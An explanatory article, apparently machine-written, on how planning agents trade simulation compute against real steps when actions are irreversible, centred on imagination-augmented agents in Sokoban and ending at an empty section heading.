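# Thinking before acting when mistakes cannot be undone: how planning agents trade computation for real-world steps

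## Irreversible actions and the case for simulating first

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a program that observes its surroundings, acts and observes the results. A planning agent also predicts the result of an action before taking it. This lets it reject a harmful action without trying it, but every prediction takes computation and time, and some predictions are wrong. How much prediction is worthwhile depends a good deal on whether the agent can undo its mistakes.

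In the puzzle game Sokoban, a mistake often cannot be undone. The player walks around a walled grid and pushes boxes onto marked squares called targets, but cannot pull a box. *PACE* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a small level with two boxes. Its agent, a neural network that reads an image of the board, chose four moves at once (left, left, left, up) and carried them out without looking at the board in between. According to the paper, the agent's internal simulation miscounted the pushes. The third move pushed the lower box into a corner that was not a target, and the fourth walked the player into a wall. To get the box out, the player would have to stand where the walls are, so the level can no longer be won, even though the game still accepts moves.

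An *irreversible action* is one after which the agent cannot return to the earlier state or to one equally good. Deleting a file that has a backup is reversible in this sense, because the restored copy is as good as the original. A *dead end* is a state from which the agent can no longer reach the goal. Sokoban players call it a deadlock, and *Localizing and Correcting Errors for LLM-based Planners* (2026) calls it a "trap state". Not every irreversible action leads to a dead end. In Sokoban, a box flat against a long wall can slide along the wall but never come away from it, which rules out some targets but leaves others. Some levels put a target in a corner, so the player has to make an irreversible push to win, and an agent that refused all such pushes could not solve them. A step into a dead end is always irreversible, because an agent that could return to a winnable position could still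 reach the goal.

A *real step* is one action the agent takes in the actual environment. A *world model* is whatever the agent uses to predict the result of an action without taking it, such as a trained network, a set of hand-written rules or a copy of the environment. *Simulation*, also called imagination, pondering or lookahead, means using a world model before acting. A *rollout* is one simulated sequence of actions and predicted results, starting from the present state, and its *depth* is the number of simulated steps in it. Each simulated step takes one *model call*, so counting model calls is a convenient way to measure how much computation planning uses. In the position above, a rollout of depth three, which takes three model calls, would have been enough to foresee the lost box, provided the world model counted the pushes correctly. A *reactive agent* chooses each action from what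 it observes, without simulating. *Tree search* is planning that branches over several actions at each state and compares the branches.

A box stuck in a corner is an easy case because the mistake is obvious at once. In other positions, a push can make the level unsolvable many moves before the problem becomes apparent. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that Sokoban is PSPACE-complete, which means no known method solves every instance quickly. An agent cannot rely on searching to any small, fixed depth to detect every deadlock.

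### Trying, simulating and asking

An agent that does not know what an action will do can try it, simulate it with a world model, or ask someone who knows.

Trying an action in the real environment avoids prediction errors and requires no model. Li and colleagues also tested their agent on the sliding puzzle, where tiles share a frame with one empty space and the agent can undo a wrong move by sliding the tile back. The mistake takes two real steps, and the agent learns for certain what the move does. Simulating first would have to take very little computation to be the better choice.

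Some actions are harder to undo than sliding a tile but, unlike pushing a box into a corner, can still be undone. Canonaco, Pozanco and Borrajo (2026), in *Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions*, measure reversibility by the cost of undoing an action. In their example of a shopping agent, returning a parcel costs 10 units and every other action costs 1. Adding an item to the cart costs 1 unit to undo. Getting from a placed order back to a full cart costs 3 units if the shop has not yet shipped the item (cancel, search again, add again) and 12 if it has. Both figures are best cases, because the item may become unavailable each time the agent tries to put it back in the cart, so the worst-case cost has no upper limit. Canonaco and colleagues suggest that an agent may treat an action as low-stakes when the recovery cost has a small, guaranteed maximum, and may need a person's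 approval when it has no maximum.

Trial and error fails as a way to learn when actions cannot be undone. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) reduces this difficulty to a problem called "Heaven or Hell". One of the agent's two actions leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and the agent has no information about which is which. Avoiding an untried action risks missing the high reward, but testing it risks getting low reward forever. Most learning algorithms with proven guarantees avoid this problem by assuming that the agent can make up for any error later or that someone resets it at intervals. Some researchers compare the agent only with the best it could do from its current state. By that measure, an agent stuck in Hell performs perfectly from then on, because nothing it could do would earn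 more reward.

Experimenters can separate the effect of irreversibility from that of general difficulty. *REVERSAL-BENCH* (2026) pairs tasks that share the same geometry, rewards and penalties. In one pair, the agent steers a point along a corridor past a region that pulls the point inward. The pull is stronger than the agent's maximum force in the irreversible version but weaker in the reversible one, where the agent can climb out. If performance drops only in the irreversible version, irreversibility is the cause.

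Simulation lets an agent make the mistake in its world model, where it does no damage. But it does not solve Heaven or Hell, because a world model contains only the information that earlier experience or a programmer put into it, and simulating only works out what that information implies. In Sokoban this can be enough, because the rule about pushing is the same in every corner. An agent whose model includes the rule can foresee a deadlock it has never encountered.

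The same limit applies to finding out which actions are irreversible. In *Learning to Undo* (2025), the agent records its state before each action and sets a deadline some number of steps ahead. It scores the action 1 if it returns to that state in time and 0 otherwise, and a running average of the scores estimates the chance of return. The method is simple and needs little memory, but the agent has to take an action to score it, and a low score may only mean that the agent never tried to go back. *When to Ask for Help* (2022) includes a task in which an agent can drop a mug beyond a boundary and then be unable to grasp it again. The experimenters supplied some of the knowledge about irreversibility as 1,000 examples of irreversible states at the start of training.

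Asking a person gives the agent information it lacks, so it can help with dangers missing from the world model, but it takes up that person's time. Anthropic's *Our framework for developing safe and trustworthy agents* gives the example of an agent that finds a company overspending on software, where the company would probably want to approve any cancellation first. Anthropic's coding agent can read files freely by default but must ask before changing them. In its guidance for its Claude models, Anthropic warns against both actions that could cause severe or irreversible harm and checking in more than necessary on simple tasks.

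### When a simulation is worth its cost

The agent should simulate when the expected loss that the simulation avoids exceeds the cost of the computation and the delay. In symbols:

*p* × *q* × *L* > *C* + *D*

Here *p* is the probability that the action the agent would otherwise take is a harmful one. It depends on the environment and also on the agent, since a well-trained reactive agent makes fewer bad choices to begin with. The share of those harmful actions that the simulation exposes is *q*. It depends on how accurate the world model is and how deep the rollouts go, and it counts only the cases where the agent has something better to do instead. *L* is the loss. For a reversible action it is the price of undoing, and for an irreversible one it can be everything the agent might still have achieved. *C* is the number of model calls times the price of each, and it grows with the number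 and depth of the rollouts. *D* is whatever goes wrong in the world while the agent computes. (False alarms belong on the right-hand side too, because an agent that gives up a good action for no reason has also lost something.)

The rule is a special case of an older one from *Reflection and Action Under Scarce Resources* (Horvitz, Cooper and Heckerman, 1989). The paper defines the expected value of computation as the expected improvement in the outcome minus the added cost of computing. The agent should stop and act once this value turns negative. The paper's example is a 75-year-old woman in intensive care who suddenly has trouble breathing. If she is in respiratory failure and gets no ventilator, she faces a high risk of cardiac arrest. If she is not in failure and doctors ventilate her anyway, weaning her off the ventilator may take a long time and leave her at risk of pneumonia. A program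 could keep refining its estimate of the probability of failure, but a patient in failure gets worse in the meantime, until treating her is worth no more than leaving her untreated. Waiting is therefore also an action, and it may be irreversible. A Sokoban board, by contrast, does not change while the agent computes, so *D* is close to zero.

Under this definition, a computation that could not change the agent's choice has no value, however informative it is. *Learning to select computations* (2017) uses the example of deciding which cities to evacuate before a tornado. If a city is so clearly at risk that no further result would change the decision to evacuate it, more computation about that city only uses up time. *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models* (2024) applies the same reasoning to language models: a model should stop thinking and act when no further computation has positive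 value.

Nobody can compute these values exactly in a realistic problem, and even estimating them takes computation. *Metareasoning for Planning Under Uncertainty* (2015) treats thinking as one of the agent's possible actions and simplifies the estimate by considering the benefit of only one more thinking step at a time. This shortcut is usually reasonable because the agent can always think again later, but it looks riskier near a dead end. If it takes four simulated steps to see that pushing a box loses the level, a single further step seems worthless, so the agent makes a push that later thinking cannot undo.

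### A worked example

Suppose an agent must take 50 steps to reach its goal, and each step carries a 2% chance of ruin. Its chance of surviving all 50 is 0.98 to the 50th power, or about 36%. If simulating each step first lets the agent detect four-fifths of the dangers, and it always has a safe alternative, the risk falls to 0.4% per step and its chance of survival rises to 0.996 to the 50th power, or about 82%. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) use the same kind of product for an agent's overall chance of avoiding catastrophe. Each factor is the chance of getting through that step given no catastrophe so far, so the multiplication holds even when the steps are not independent.

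Simulating first gains about 45 percentage points and takes about 45 simulations on average (fewer than 50, because some attempts still end early). It is worthwhile as long as the computation for each simulation is worth less than about 1% of the value of reaching the goal. If every mistake were instead like sliding a tile the wrong way, and took two real steps to fix, each simulation would save 1.6% of two steps, or about a thirtieth of a real step. The computation for each simulation would then have to be worth less than that.

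The chance of survival falls sharply on longer tasks. Over 500 steps, the agent without simulation survives about once in 24,000 attempts, and the agent with simulation survives 13% of the time. To get back to 82%, the agent with simulation would need to catch 98% of the dangers in simulation.

Risk may also be concentrated in a few steps. If all the risk in the 50-step task comes from ten irreversible steps, each with a 10% chance of ruin, the agent survives about 35% of the time without simulation. Simulating before only those ten steps raises survival to about 82% and takes a fifth of the computation needed to simulate before all 50, but the agent must be able to identify the ten steps. The example also optimistically assumes that simulation catches four-fifths of the dangers at every step, whereas a world model that doesn't include a particular danger will miss it every time.

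### Computation in training and computation before acting

Developers can also use more computation during training, before the agent faces a real decision. A Sokoban agent can lose millions of levels in training because it can easily start a new one, and afterwards a reactive agent picks each move with a single pass through its network. Some developers use world models only for training. In *Imagination-Augmented Agents for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Weber, Racanière and colleagues (2017) mention a line of work in which models supply extra training data but play no part when the agent acts, whereas their own agents simulate before each move. In *Agents that imagine and plan*, Pascanu, Weber and colleagues (2017) test an agent on newly generated levels and give it one attempt at each, so it has to do any experimenting inside its model. Language models have moved in a similar direction.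 In *Agentic Large Language Models*, van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) describe a growing role for learning at inference time, when someone is using the model, after a long emphasis on training.

Training and simulation before acting can partly replace each other. Training lowers *p*, the chance that the agent's unaided choice is a bad one, across all situations that resemble its training. Simulation tests possible actions in the position the agent faces, even if training never covered it. The decision rule is about the computation used for simulation, which the agent trades directly against real steps. A developer trains the agent once, and that computation serves every later decision, while each simulation requires new computation whether or not there is any danger to find.

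## Imagination-augmented agents in Sokoban

In 2017, Weber and colleagues at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, wrote that agents with a world model trade real steps for computation "by pondering before acting". They considered this essential wherever actions can have catastrophic outcomes, and they used Sokoban to test it. They called their design the *imagination-augmented agent*, or I2A. (The conference proceedings list Sébastien Racanière as first author, so some later papers cite the work under that name.)

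At the time, the most successful agents for games played from images had no world model and learned by trial and error which actions earn reward. Agents that combined a learned world model with a standard planning method usually did worse. Each simulated step starts from the previous prediction, so errors build up along a rollout, and a planner that picks the highest predicted reward tends to favour actions whose results the model overestimates. Weber and colleagues trained a network to learn from experience how useful the model's predictions were, rather than trying to build a perfect model.

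### How the agent chooses a move

The agent receives an 80 by 80 pixel colour image of a 10 by 10 grid, but not the rules of the game. Its world model is a convolutional network, a neural network that applies the same small filters all over an image. The model takes the current image and one action, and predicts the next image and the reward. Its first layer reads the image in blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, each covering one square of the grid. This design suits Sokoban because a move changes only the squares near the player and a push works the same way everywhere.

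Before each real step, the agent simulates five rollouts, each starting with a different one of the five actions in this version of the game. In each rollout, the world model predicts the next image, takes that image as its next input, and continues until the rollout reaches its full depth.

Each rollout also needs a way to choose the actions after the first. Weber and colleagues tried random choices and a network trained in advance, but they found it particularly efficient to use a small reactive network that imitates the agent. During training, this *rollout policy* receives the same real images as the full agent and learns to match its action probabilities, a method called distillation. A rollout therefore predicts what would happen if the agent took a given action and then carried on roughly as usual. Because the imitation is imperfect, the rollout policy's choices vary somewhat more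 than the agent's, which may help exploration.

One weakness of this scheme is that it simulates only one continuation for each action. If the rollout policy makes a mistake on the third simulated step, a good first move can appear to end badly. *Learning and Querying Fast Generative Models for Reinforcement Learning* (Buesing, Weber and colleagues, 2018), a follow-up by much of the same team, described how best to design a rollout policy as an open problem.

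Next, an *encoder* condenses each rollout into 512 numbers. The encoder is a recurrent network, which reads a sequence one item at a time and keeps a running memory. It reads each rollout backwards, from the last predicted image to the first, to match the order in which planning methods usually compute values. They work backwards because a position's value depends on the positions that can follow it. The reading order made little difference. A separate path through the network uses no model and processes only the real image, as a reactive agent would.

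The final layers take the five encoded rollouts and the output of the model-free path, and produce a probability for each action and an estimate of future reward. The agent samples an action from these probabilities, takes one real step, and starts again from the new image.

The agent has no fixed rule for using the rollouts. Rewards from the real game train the encoder and the final layers, so the agent learns to use whatever in the simulations helps it earn reward and to ignore the rest. If it ignored the simulations entirely, it would be an ordinary reactive agent. But the agent does not choose which rollouts to run, so Chung, Anokhin and Krueger (2023), in *Thinker*, do not count it among agents that learn to plan.

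With rollouts of depth five, the agent makes 25 model calls before every real step, whether it is about to push a box towards a corner or walk across an empty floor. In the experiments, this made it slower than the reactive agents, but always by a factor of less than ten per real step. Some recent agents adjust how much they simulate. The agent in *Imagine-then-Plan* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also combines simulated futures with the current observation, but it varies the depth according to the task and the stage it has reached.

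### Results on new levels

A program generated a new level for each attempt. It carved out a room, put four boxes on their targets and then played the game in reverse, pulling the boxes away, so every level had a solution. Fewer than 0.7% of 40 million generated levels were repeats, so the agent could not succeed by memorising them.

The agent earned 10 points for solving a level and 1 point for pushing a box onto a target. It lost 1 point for pushing a box off a target and 0.1 points at every step. An episode ended when the agent solved the level or after 120 steps. Trapping a box, for example by pushing it into a corner, brought no extra penalty. The agent only missed out on points later, perhaps dozens of steps after the mistake, which made dead ends hard to learn about from rewards alone.

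After about a billion real steps of training, the I2A with rollouts of depth five solved 85% of levels, while the standard reactive network stayed under 60%. A larger reactive network, with slightly more parameters (adjustable numbers) than the I2A, reached 70%, so size explains less than half of the difference. Weber and colleagues tuned each design separately and averaged the learning curves over the best three agents, so a typical run may have scored lower.

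Deeper rollouts improved performance, but with diminishing returns. The agent learned clearly faster and reached a better final score at depth three than at depth one, and depth five improved on depth three. At depth 15 its score passed 90%, but it needed three times as many model calls as at depth five and ran much more slowly, so Weber and colleagues used depth five for most of their tests. Peer review may have prompted them to include the depth-15 result. According to the reviews published by NIPS (2017), the conference where the paper appeared, the submitted version stated that rollouts longer than five steps brought no improvement. One reviewer asked for results at depths 10 and 15, and the published version includes a curve for 15.

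The agents trained only on levels with four boxes. Weber and colleagues then tested them on levels with fewer and with more:

| Boxes | I2A, depth five | Standard reactive network |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.5% | 97% |
| 2 | 97% | 87% |
| 3 | 92% | 72% |
| 4 | 87% | 60% |
| 5 | 77% | 47% |
| 6 | 66% | 32% |
| 7 | 53% | 23% |

Each extra box adds ways to block the others, and the I2A's lead grows from 2.5 percentage points with one box to 34 with six. This is probably because pushing works the same way with any number of boxes, so the world model remains useful on levels unlike those in training. The rest of the agent seems to generalize less well, since the I2A fails almost half the time with seven boxes. The four-box scores here are slightly higher than in the learning curves.

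The reactive networks in this comparison were weak by later standards. In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (2019), Guez, Mirza and colleagues, including Weber and Racanière, ran the I2A again with rollouts of depth 15. It solved 84% of test levels after a billion steps. A convolutional network with no world model, more layers than the 2017 baseline, and about a quarter as many parameters as the I2A solved 92%. A much larger ResNet solved 96%, and a recurrent network solved 99%.

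Guez and colleagues give two reasons why the I2A fell short of its original 90%. They trained it on a fixed set of levels, which it partly memorised, and they trained the world model alongside the agent instead of in advance. But even 90% would have been the lowest of the four scores. Simulation helped a small network a great deal in 2017, but that result does not show that Sokoban requires simulation with an explicit world model, because better networks made bad moves even less likely through training alone.

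### Why five steps help when a solution takes fifty

The best agents took about 50 steps to solve a level, so a rollout of depth five covers only about a tenth of a solution. The rollout only needs to run far enough for the agent to recognise a mistake, because the agent simulates again before every step and has learned from earlier levels which kinds of position tend to lead to success.

Many Sokoban mistakes are recognisable immediately, because the image right after the push shows that the level is lost. The guide to deadlocks published with JSoko, a Sokoban program, describes squares that are dead from the start of a level, meaning that a box pushed onto one can never reach a target, whatever happens elsewhere. It also describes *freeze deadlocks*, in which a push leaves a box off target and permanently stuck. For example, two boxes side by side against a wall are stuck because each blocks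 the other and the player cannot get behind either to push it away from the wall. Weber and colleagues give pushing boxes against walls, in certain contexts, as an example of what short rollouts can teach an agent to avoid.

A rollout of depth one would be enough for these cases, as long as the push is the next action. Deeper rollouts can reveal problems that develop over several moves, such as a push that leaves no room to get behind another box. They also let the agent see where its current path leads while it is still walking towards a box, when changing course would take only a few extra steps.

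*Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022) gives a general condition under which short lookahead is enough to avoid failure. It calls a state irrecoverable if the agent has not yet failed but every possible sequence of actions leads to failure. If failure always follows within some fixed number of steps after the agent enters such a state, a planner with a perfect model can avoid both irrecoverable states and failures by looking that many steps ahead.

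Sokoban does not meet this condition at depth five. The game does not indicate when a box is trapped, and the only definite sign of failure is that the 120 steps run out. The I2A gets around this problem because its encoder and final layers have learned to recognise unpromising positions. The rollout only has to reach a position that the network recognises as bad, which may happen long before the episode ends. A rollout of depth five would still miss a deadlock that takes ten more moves to become recognisable, which may be part of the reason the agent did better at depth 15.

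Later results support the view that short rollouts can be enough. Chung and colleagues built an agent that chooses which actions to simulate, and they limited rollouts to five steps because a learned model may be inaccurate further ahead. After 50 million frames of training, a twentieth of what the I2A used, the agent solved about 95% of four-box levels, compared with 57% for the same learning algorithm without a world model. It also learned to stop a rollout and return to the current position once the simulation had entered an irreversible state, which saved computation.

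*On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues, 2020) studied MuZero, an agent that runs tree search in a learned world model and solved 97% of Sokoban levels. Across a range of games and control tasks, shallow search usually worked as well as deep search, except in the most difficult reasoning tasks. This evidence is less direct because the agents in the depth experiments searched only during training, not in the final test.

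### Control experiments

Unlike a standard reactive network, an I2A has a world model, but it also has an encoder and does more computation before each move, and either of these might improve its play. To separate the effects, Weber and colleagues built a *copy-model agent*, in which a function that returns its input unchanged replaces the world model, so every rollout repeats the current image. This agent has the same architecture, number of trainable parameters and amount of computation as the I2A, but its rollouts contain no information about the future. In Sokoban it performed far worse than the I2A.

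One of the NIPS reviewers saw no purpose in the copy model and asked for a larger reactive network instead. The published paper includes both. The larger network shows that extra parameters cannot account for the whole gain, and the copy-model agent shows the same for extra processing.

MiniPacman, a small maze game that Weber and colleagues also used, shows why the second check was needed. Ghosts chase the player, and the game ends when one catches it. In the regular version, the standard network scored 192, the I2A 859 and the copy-model agent 919, so the improvement there did not come from predicting the future. The five versions differ in what earns and loses points. In the three that deduct 20 points for being caught, the I2A clearly beat the copy-model agent (23 to 3, 334 to 33 and 294 to −30). In the two with no such penalty, the scores were much closer (859 to 919 and 214 to 178).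 This fits the idea that simulation is most useful when mistakes are heavily penalized, although five versions are few and they differ in other ways too.

*Train An Imaginative Agent* (2026) describes a similar but harsher test. Replacing an agent's predicted images with the latest real one cut its success rate in Sokoban from 40% to 0%. That agent had learned to rely on its predictions before they were removed, whereas the copy-model agent trained from the start with rollouts that contained nothing new.

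In another control, Weber and colleagues removed the reward predictions, so the world model predicted only images. At first this agent did clearly worse than the full I2A, and a reviewer of the submitted version noted that it was close to the reactive baseline. After three billion training steps it approached 80%, which the standard network never reached with the same amount of training. Predicted rewards evidently speed up learning, but the agent can manage without them. Trapping a box changes the score very little within five steps, so a predicted score would give little warning of it, but the predicted image shows the box in the corner.

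The most informative experiment used a deliberately poor world model. It had fewer parameters, and its predictions visibly deteriorated over a five-step rollout, with objects disappearing from the board or appearing twice. The I2A trained with this model performed about as well as the one with the accurate model, and even finished ahead. Weber and colleagues called this surprising and attributed it to random differences in the networks' starting values, though they could not rule out that the noisy predictions had helped training.

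They then tested a version without the encoder, which took the simulated rewards at face value. For each action *a*, it computed a score from the corresponding rollout:

*score*(*a*) = *r*₀ + γ*r*₁ + γ²*r*₂ + … + *V*(*x*)

The *r* terms are the rewards the world model predicts at each step, and γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. *V*(*x*) is a learned estimate of the reward still to come after the last predicted image, *x*. The agent chose actions according to these scores, much as a classical planner would. It did about as well as the standard reactive network when the world model was accurate, but its performance collapsed with the poor model. If a box has vanished from the last predicted image, *V* evaluates a position that cannot occur, and the formula does not correct for this.

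This comparison changes more than the encoder, because the version without one also lacked the model-free path, and its curves came from a single agent instead of an average. Still, the full I2A must have obtained useful information from the poor model's rollouts. If it had ignored them and relied on the real image through its model-free path, it would have amounted to a standard reactive network, which solves less than 60% of levels, but it scored well above that with the poor model.

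Weber and colleagues suggest that the encoder learned to use the first few predictions, where errors are small, and to ignore the later ones. The errors may also follow patterns, in which case an encoder that has processed millions of rollouts could learn what a vanished box usually means. In either case, the agent has learned to interpret one particular model. Each agent was tested with the same model it had trained with, on levels from the same generator, so the experiment does not show how an agent would handle unfamiliar kinds of errors.

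### Training data and resets

Weber and colleagues trained the world model on recordings of a partly trained reactive agent rather than one that moves at random, because a random agent would seldom earn rewards for the model to learn from. They say this stage, including training the recorded agent, took under 100 million frames, each of which is one real step. They then froze the world model and trained the rest of the I2A. Even counting the frames used for the world model, the I2A overtook the reactive networks after about 300 million frames.

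Using a partly trained agent probably also helped the model learn what happens after a bad push. Such an agent still makes plenty of mistakes, so its recordings should include many boxes stuck in corners and against walls. Recordings of expert play would contain far fewer.

During training, a mistake was irreversible only until the episode ended. An agent that pushed a box into a corner could keep moving until its 120 steps ran out, and then the program gave it a new level. The agent trained for a billion steps, at no more than 120 per level, so it played at least eight million levels. Even when fully trained, it failed about 15% of the time, so it must have failed more than a million levels during training, though perhaps some only because it ran out of time. The agent learned from those failures which simulated positions to avoid.

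Pascanu and colleagues gave the agent a single attempt at each level, which tests whether it can avoid a deadlock in a layout it has never seen, but not whether it could learn about deadlocks without ever causing one, as an agent without resets would have to. The I2A needed fewer real steps than the reactive networks to reach the same score, but it still needed hundreds of millions.

Weber and colleagues used the world model to let the trained I2A play a whole level in simulation, restarting up to ten times if it failed. The agent then carried out a sequence of moves in the real game only if that sequence had solved the simulated level. This raised the share of levels solved from 87% to 95%, but it requires a nearly perfect world model, because one wrong prediction among 50 can ruin the plan. Although their more accurate model looked perfect to the naked eye, the agent solved only 83% of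 levels on its first simulated attempt, compared with 87% in the real game. Weber and colleagues attribute the difference to small errors in the model.

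## How cost and error grow with the number and depth of rollouts

If an agent simulates *n* rollouts of depth *d* before every real step, a task of *T* real steps takes

*model calls* = *n* × *d* × *T*

The I2A makes 25 calls per real step, or 1,250 over a level of 50 steps. Weber and colleagues measured about 1,400 per level. Failed levels may explain the difference, since they run for the full 120 steps. An agent that solves 87% of levels in 50 steps each and fails the rest would average 59 steps, or about 1,480 calls.

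The number and depth of rollouts contribute equally to this total, but depth can add more to the delay before each move. An agent can run its rollouts in parallel, but the steps within a rollout must run in sequence because each starts from the image produced by the last. With enough hardware, 50 rollouts take about as long as five, but rollouts of depth 15 take three times as long as rollouts of depth five. In the decision rule *p* × *q* × *L* > *C* + *D*, extra rollouts mostly raise *C*, the price of the computation, while extra depth also raises *D*, the harm that occurs during the delay. Parallel rollouts may partly explain why 25 model calls slowed the I2A by less than a factor of ten.

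### Fixed rollouts and search trees

A planner could instead simulate every possible sequence of actions. With five actions, a full tree of depth *d* contains 5 + 5² + … + 5^*d* simulated steps:

| Depth | Five fixed rollouts | Full tree |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 |
| 3 | 15 | 155 |
| 5 | 25 | 3,905 |
| 10 | 50 | about 12 million |
| 15 | 75 | about 38 billion |

Many of these steps lead to positions that the tree already contains. There are 3,125 possible five-step sequences, but a player who doesn't touch a box can end up on at most 61 different squares. A 10 by 10 level has at most 64 squares of floor, so four boxes and a player can form at most about 38 million arrangements, a thousandth of the 38 billion steps in the tree. A planner that recognises repeated positions avoids much of this computation, but there can still be far too many positions to examine before each move.

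Monte Carlo tree search builds only part of the tree. It repeatedly follows a path of simulated actions down to a position it has not yet tried, estimates how good that position is, and uses the estimate to update every position along the path. It favours branches that have scored well so far but sometimes returns to ones it has tried less often. After many rounds, the agent takes whichever immediate action has the best estimate.

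Weber and colleagues compared tree search with the I2A on Sokoban. Tree search needed about 25,000 model calls per level to solve 87% of levels, roughly 18 times as many as the I2A. It needed about 100,000 to solve 95%, while the I2A needed about 4,000 when allowed up to ten simulated retries. Random search needed millions of calls.

The tree search had some advantages in this comparison. It used a perfect simulator, recognised repeated positions, and evaluated positions with a network that read a compact description of the board instead of an image. But that network had learned from the games of a reactive agent that solved just under 60% of levels, so its estimates reflected mediocre play. A better evaluator might have narrowed the gap. Counting only model calls also leaves out the computation done by the I2A's encoder and the billion real steps of training that produced its rollout policy.

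The retries added relatively little computation because the agent retried only the levels it had failed in simulation. Each simulated move takes 26 calls, 25 for the agent's own rollouts and one to carry out the move in the model. A successful attempt of 50 moves therefore takes about 1,300 calls, and most levels needed only one attempt. A failed attempt takes about 3,100 if it runs to the 120-step limit. If the agent failed ten times on each of the 5% of levels it never solved, those failures would account for about 1,600 of the average of 4,000 calls. An agent that runs a fixed number of rollouts before every step cannot shift computation towards difficult levels in this way.

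Most of the saving over tree search comes from the learned rollout policy. At depth five, the I2A simulates five of the 3,125 possible sequences. Because the policy imitates the agent, these rollouts spend few calls on walking into walls or pacing back and forth, and they tend to include the mistakes the agent is about to make. But they can miss a good plan that the agent would seldom choose. For example, some levels require the player to push a box off its target to make room for another. If the policy rarely does this, its rollouts will not show that the plan works, and a first move that leads to the only solution may look useless. Tree search would eventually use some of its extra calls to try the unusual continuation.

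### Sparse sampling

In Sokoban, the same push from the same position always has the same result. Where chance plays a part, each action can lead to many different states, and a full tree has to branch over all of those as well. Kearns, Mansour and Ng (2001), in *A Sparse Sampling Algorithm for Near-Optimal Planning in Large Markov Decision Processes*, proved that a planner can do well with a small sample of them. Their algorithm tries each of *k* actions *C* times in a simulator, does the same from every state that results, and continues to depth *H*. It then works back up the tree. For each action it averages the values of the *C* sampled states, and it takes the highest average as the value of the state above. The number of model calls is roughly

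(*k* × *C*)^*H*

The sample size *C* depends on the accuracy required, the size of the rewards and the depth, but not on the number of states in the environment, which may even be infinite. The planner only needs the average value of the next states, which a handful of samples can estimate even if they give a poor picture of which states might come next. Similarly, the accuracy of an opinion poll depends on how many people answer, and hardly at all on the size of the country.

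The amount of computation still grows exponentially with depth. Suppose there are five actions, rewards lie between 0 and 1, and each step's reward counts for 90% as much as the one before. To guarantee a result within a tenth of the maximum possible value, the formulas in the proof require a depth of 79 and give an upper bound on model calls that is more than 900 digits long, which is impractical. Kearns and colleagues suggest several ways to reduce the computation, such as merging repeated states and taking fewer samples deeper in the tree, where errors matter less. One such scheme reduces the running time to its square root. A planner can also stop early and use a learned estimate of the value of the last states, as the I2A does in effect.

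Any planner that has only a simulator will face some environments where the computation it needs grows exponentially with depth. Kearns and colleagues prove this with a tree-shaped environment in which the agent chooses left or right *H* times and only one of the 2^*H* endpoints has a reward. Nothing along the way indicates where the reward is, so the planner has to try a large share of the endpoints, of which there are about a quadrillion at depth 50. Most Sokoban levels are much easier to search, because boxes near their targets and boxes stuck in corners give some indication of whether a plan is working. The I2A has learned to use these signs, whereas a general-purpose planner would have to search again from every position.

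### How many rollouts it takes to find a hazard

If a hazard appears in a fraction *h* of rollouts, and the rollouts are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* rollouts reveals it is

1 − (1 − *h*)^*n*

If a hazard appears in 1% of rollouts, the chance of seeing it at least once is about 5% with five rollouts and 95% with 300. A 95% chance takes about 3/*h* rollouts, where *h* is the fraction of rollouts in which the hazard appears, so a hazard ten times rarer takes ten times as many. At depth five, running 300 rollouts before every real step of a 50-step level takes 75,000 model calls, not far below the number tree search needed to solve 95% of Sokoban levels.

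A rollout policy that steers towards hazards can need far fewer rollouts to find one. If it makes the hazard appear in 10% of rollouts, 29 rollouts are enough for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. The agent then has to account for the hazard being rarer in reality than in its simulations, or it will become too cautious.

The same formula applies to false alarms. Suppose errors in the world model cause a disaster to appear in 1% of rollouts from a safe action. An agent that simulates 300 rollouts and rejects any action that ever leads to disaster would reject 95% of safe actions. Counting the disasters does not help much, because adding a real 1% hazard would only raise the expected count from three to about six, and chance alone often produces a difference of that size. To detect rare hazards reliably, an agent needs a model whose errors are rarer than the hazards.

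The calculation also assumes that rollouts fail independently. If the world model omits a hazard, *h* is zero no matter how many rollouts the agent runs.

### How errors build up with depth

If a world model predicts each step correctly with probability 1 − *e*, and errors are independent, the chance that a whole rollout of depth *d* is correct is (1 − *e*)^*d*. With a 5% error rate, that chance is 77% at depth five, 46% at depth 15 and 8% at depth 50. With a 1% error rate, the figures are 95%, 86% and 61%. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites an accuracy of about 99% per step for language models trained to predict structured text games. That is good enough for short rollouts, but a 50-step rollout would have about a 40% chance of containing an error.

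In practice, prediction errors are seldom independent, because small ones feed into later predictions, as *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) describes. After a wrong prediction, the model may have to predict from a state unlike any in its training data, where it is less accurate than usual.

The board game Diplomacy provides a way to check the formula. Seven players secretly write orders for their armies and fleets, and all the orders take effect at once. In one test in *From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds*, Ni, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave language models every player's orders and had them predict the board for five rounds in a row. Qwen3-8B, an open model that the researchers had trained on 20,000 examples from the game, got the entire fifth board right 69% of the time when it started from the true fourth board. If every step were that accurate and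 errors were independent, 15% of five-step rollouts would end correctly. When the model worked from its own predictions, 13% did. A smaller model got 6%, compared with 12% from the formula, and GPT-6-Sol, which had no special training on the game, got 0.2%, compared with 6%. The comparison is rough because accuracy varies between phases of the game, but all three models did worse than independent errors would imply, and the two weaker ones did much worse.

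A rollout can still be useful when part of it is wrong. On a measure that gives credit for each correctly placed unit, Qwen3-8B scored 94 out of 100 after five steps, compared with 98 when it started from the true board. Whether the remaining errors matter depends on what the agent uses the rollout to check. A misplaced distant box may not affect a Sokoban agent's plan, but the agent will miss a deadlock if the model miscounts pushes next to a wall.

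One way to limit these errors is to take fewer, longer steps. *Beyond the Next Step* (2026) trains a model to predict the result of several actions at once, so that fewer predictions feed into one another. On the longest version of a task where the agent must go through a door into a second room, success rose from 36% with a one-step model to 68%. The paper reports the best of three planners for its own model in each setting, which probably inflates this result somewhat.

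### Why the best depth is limited

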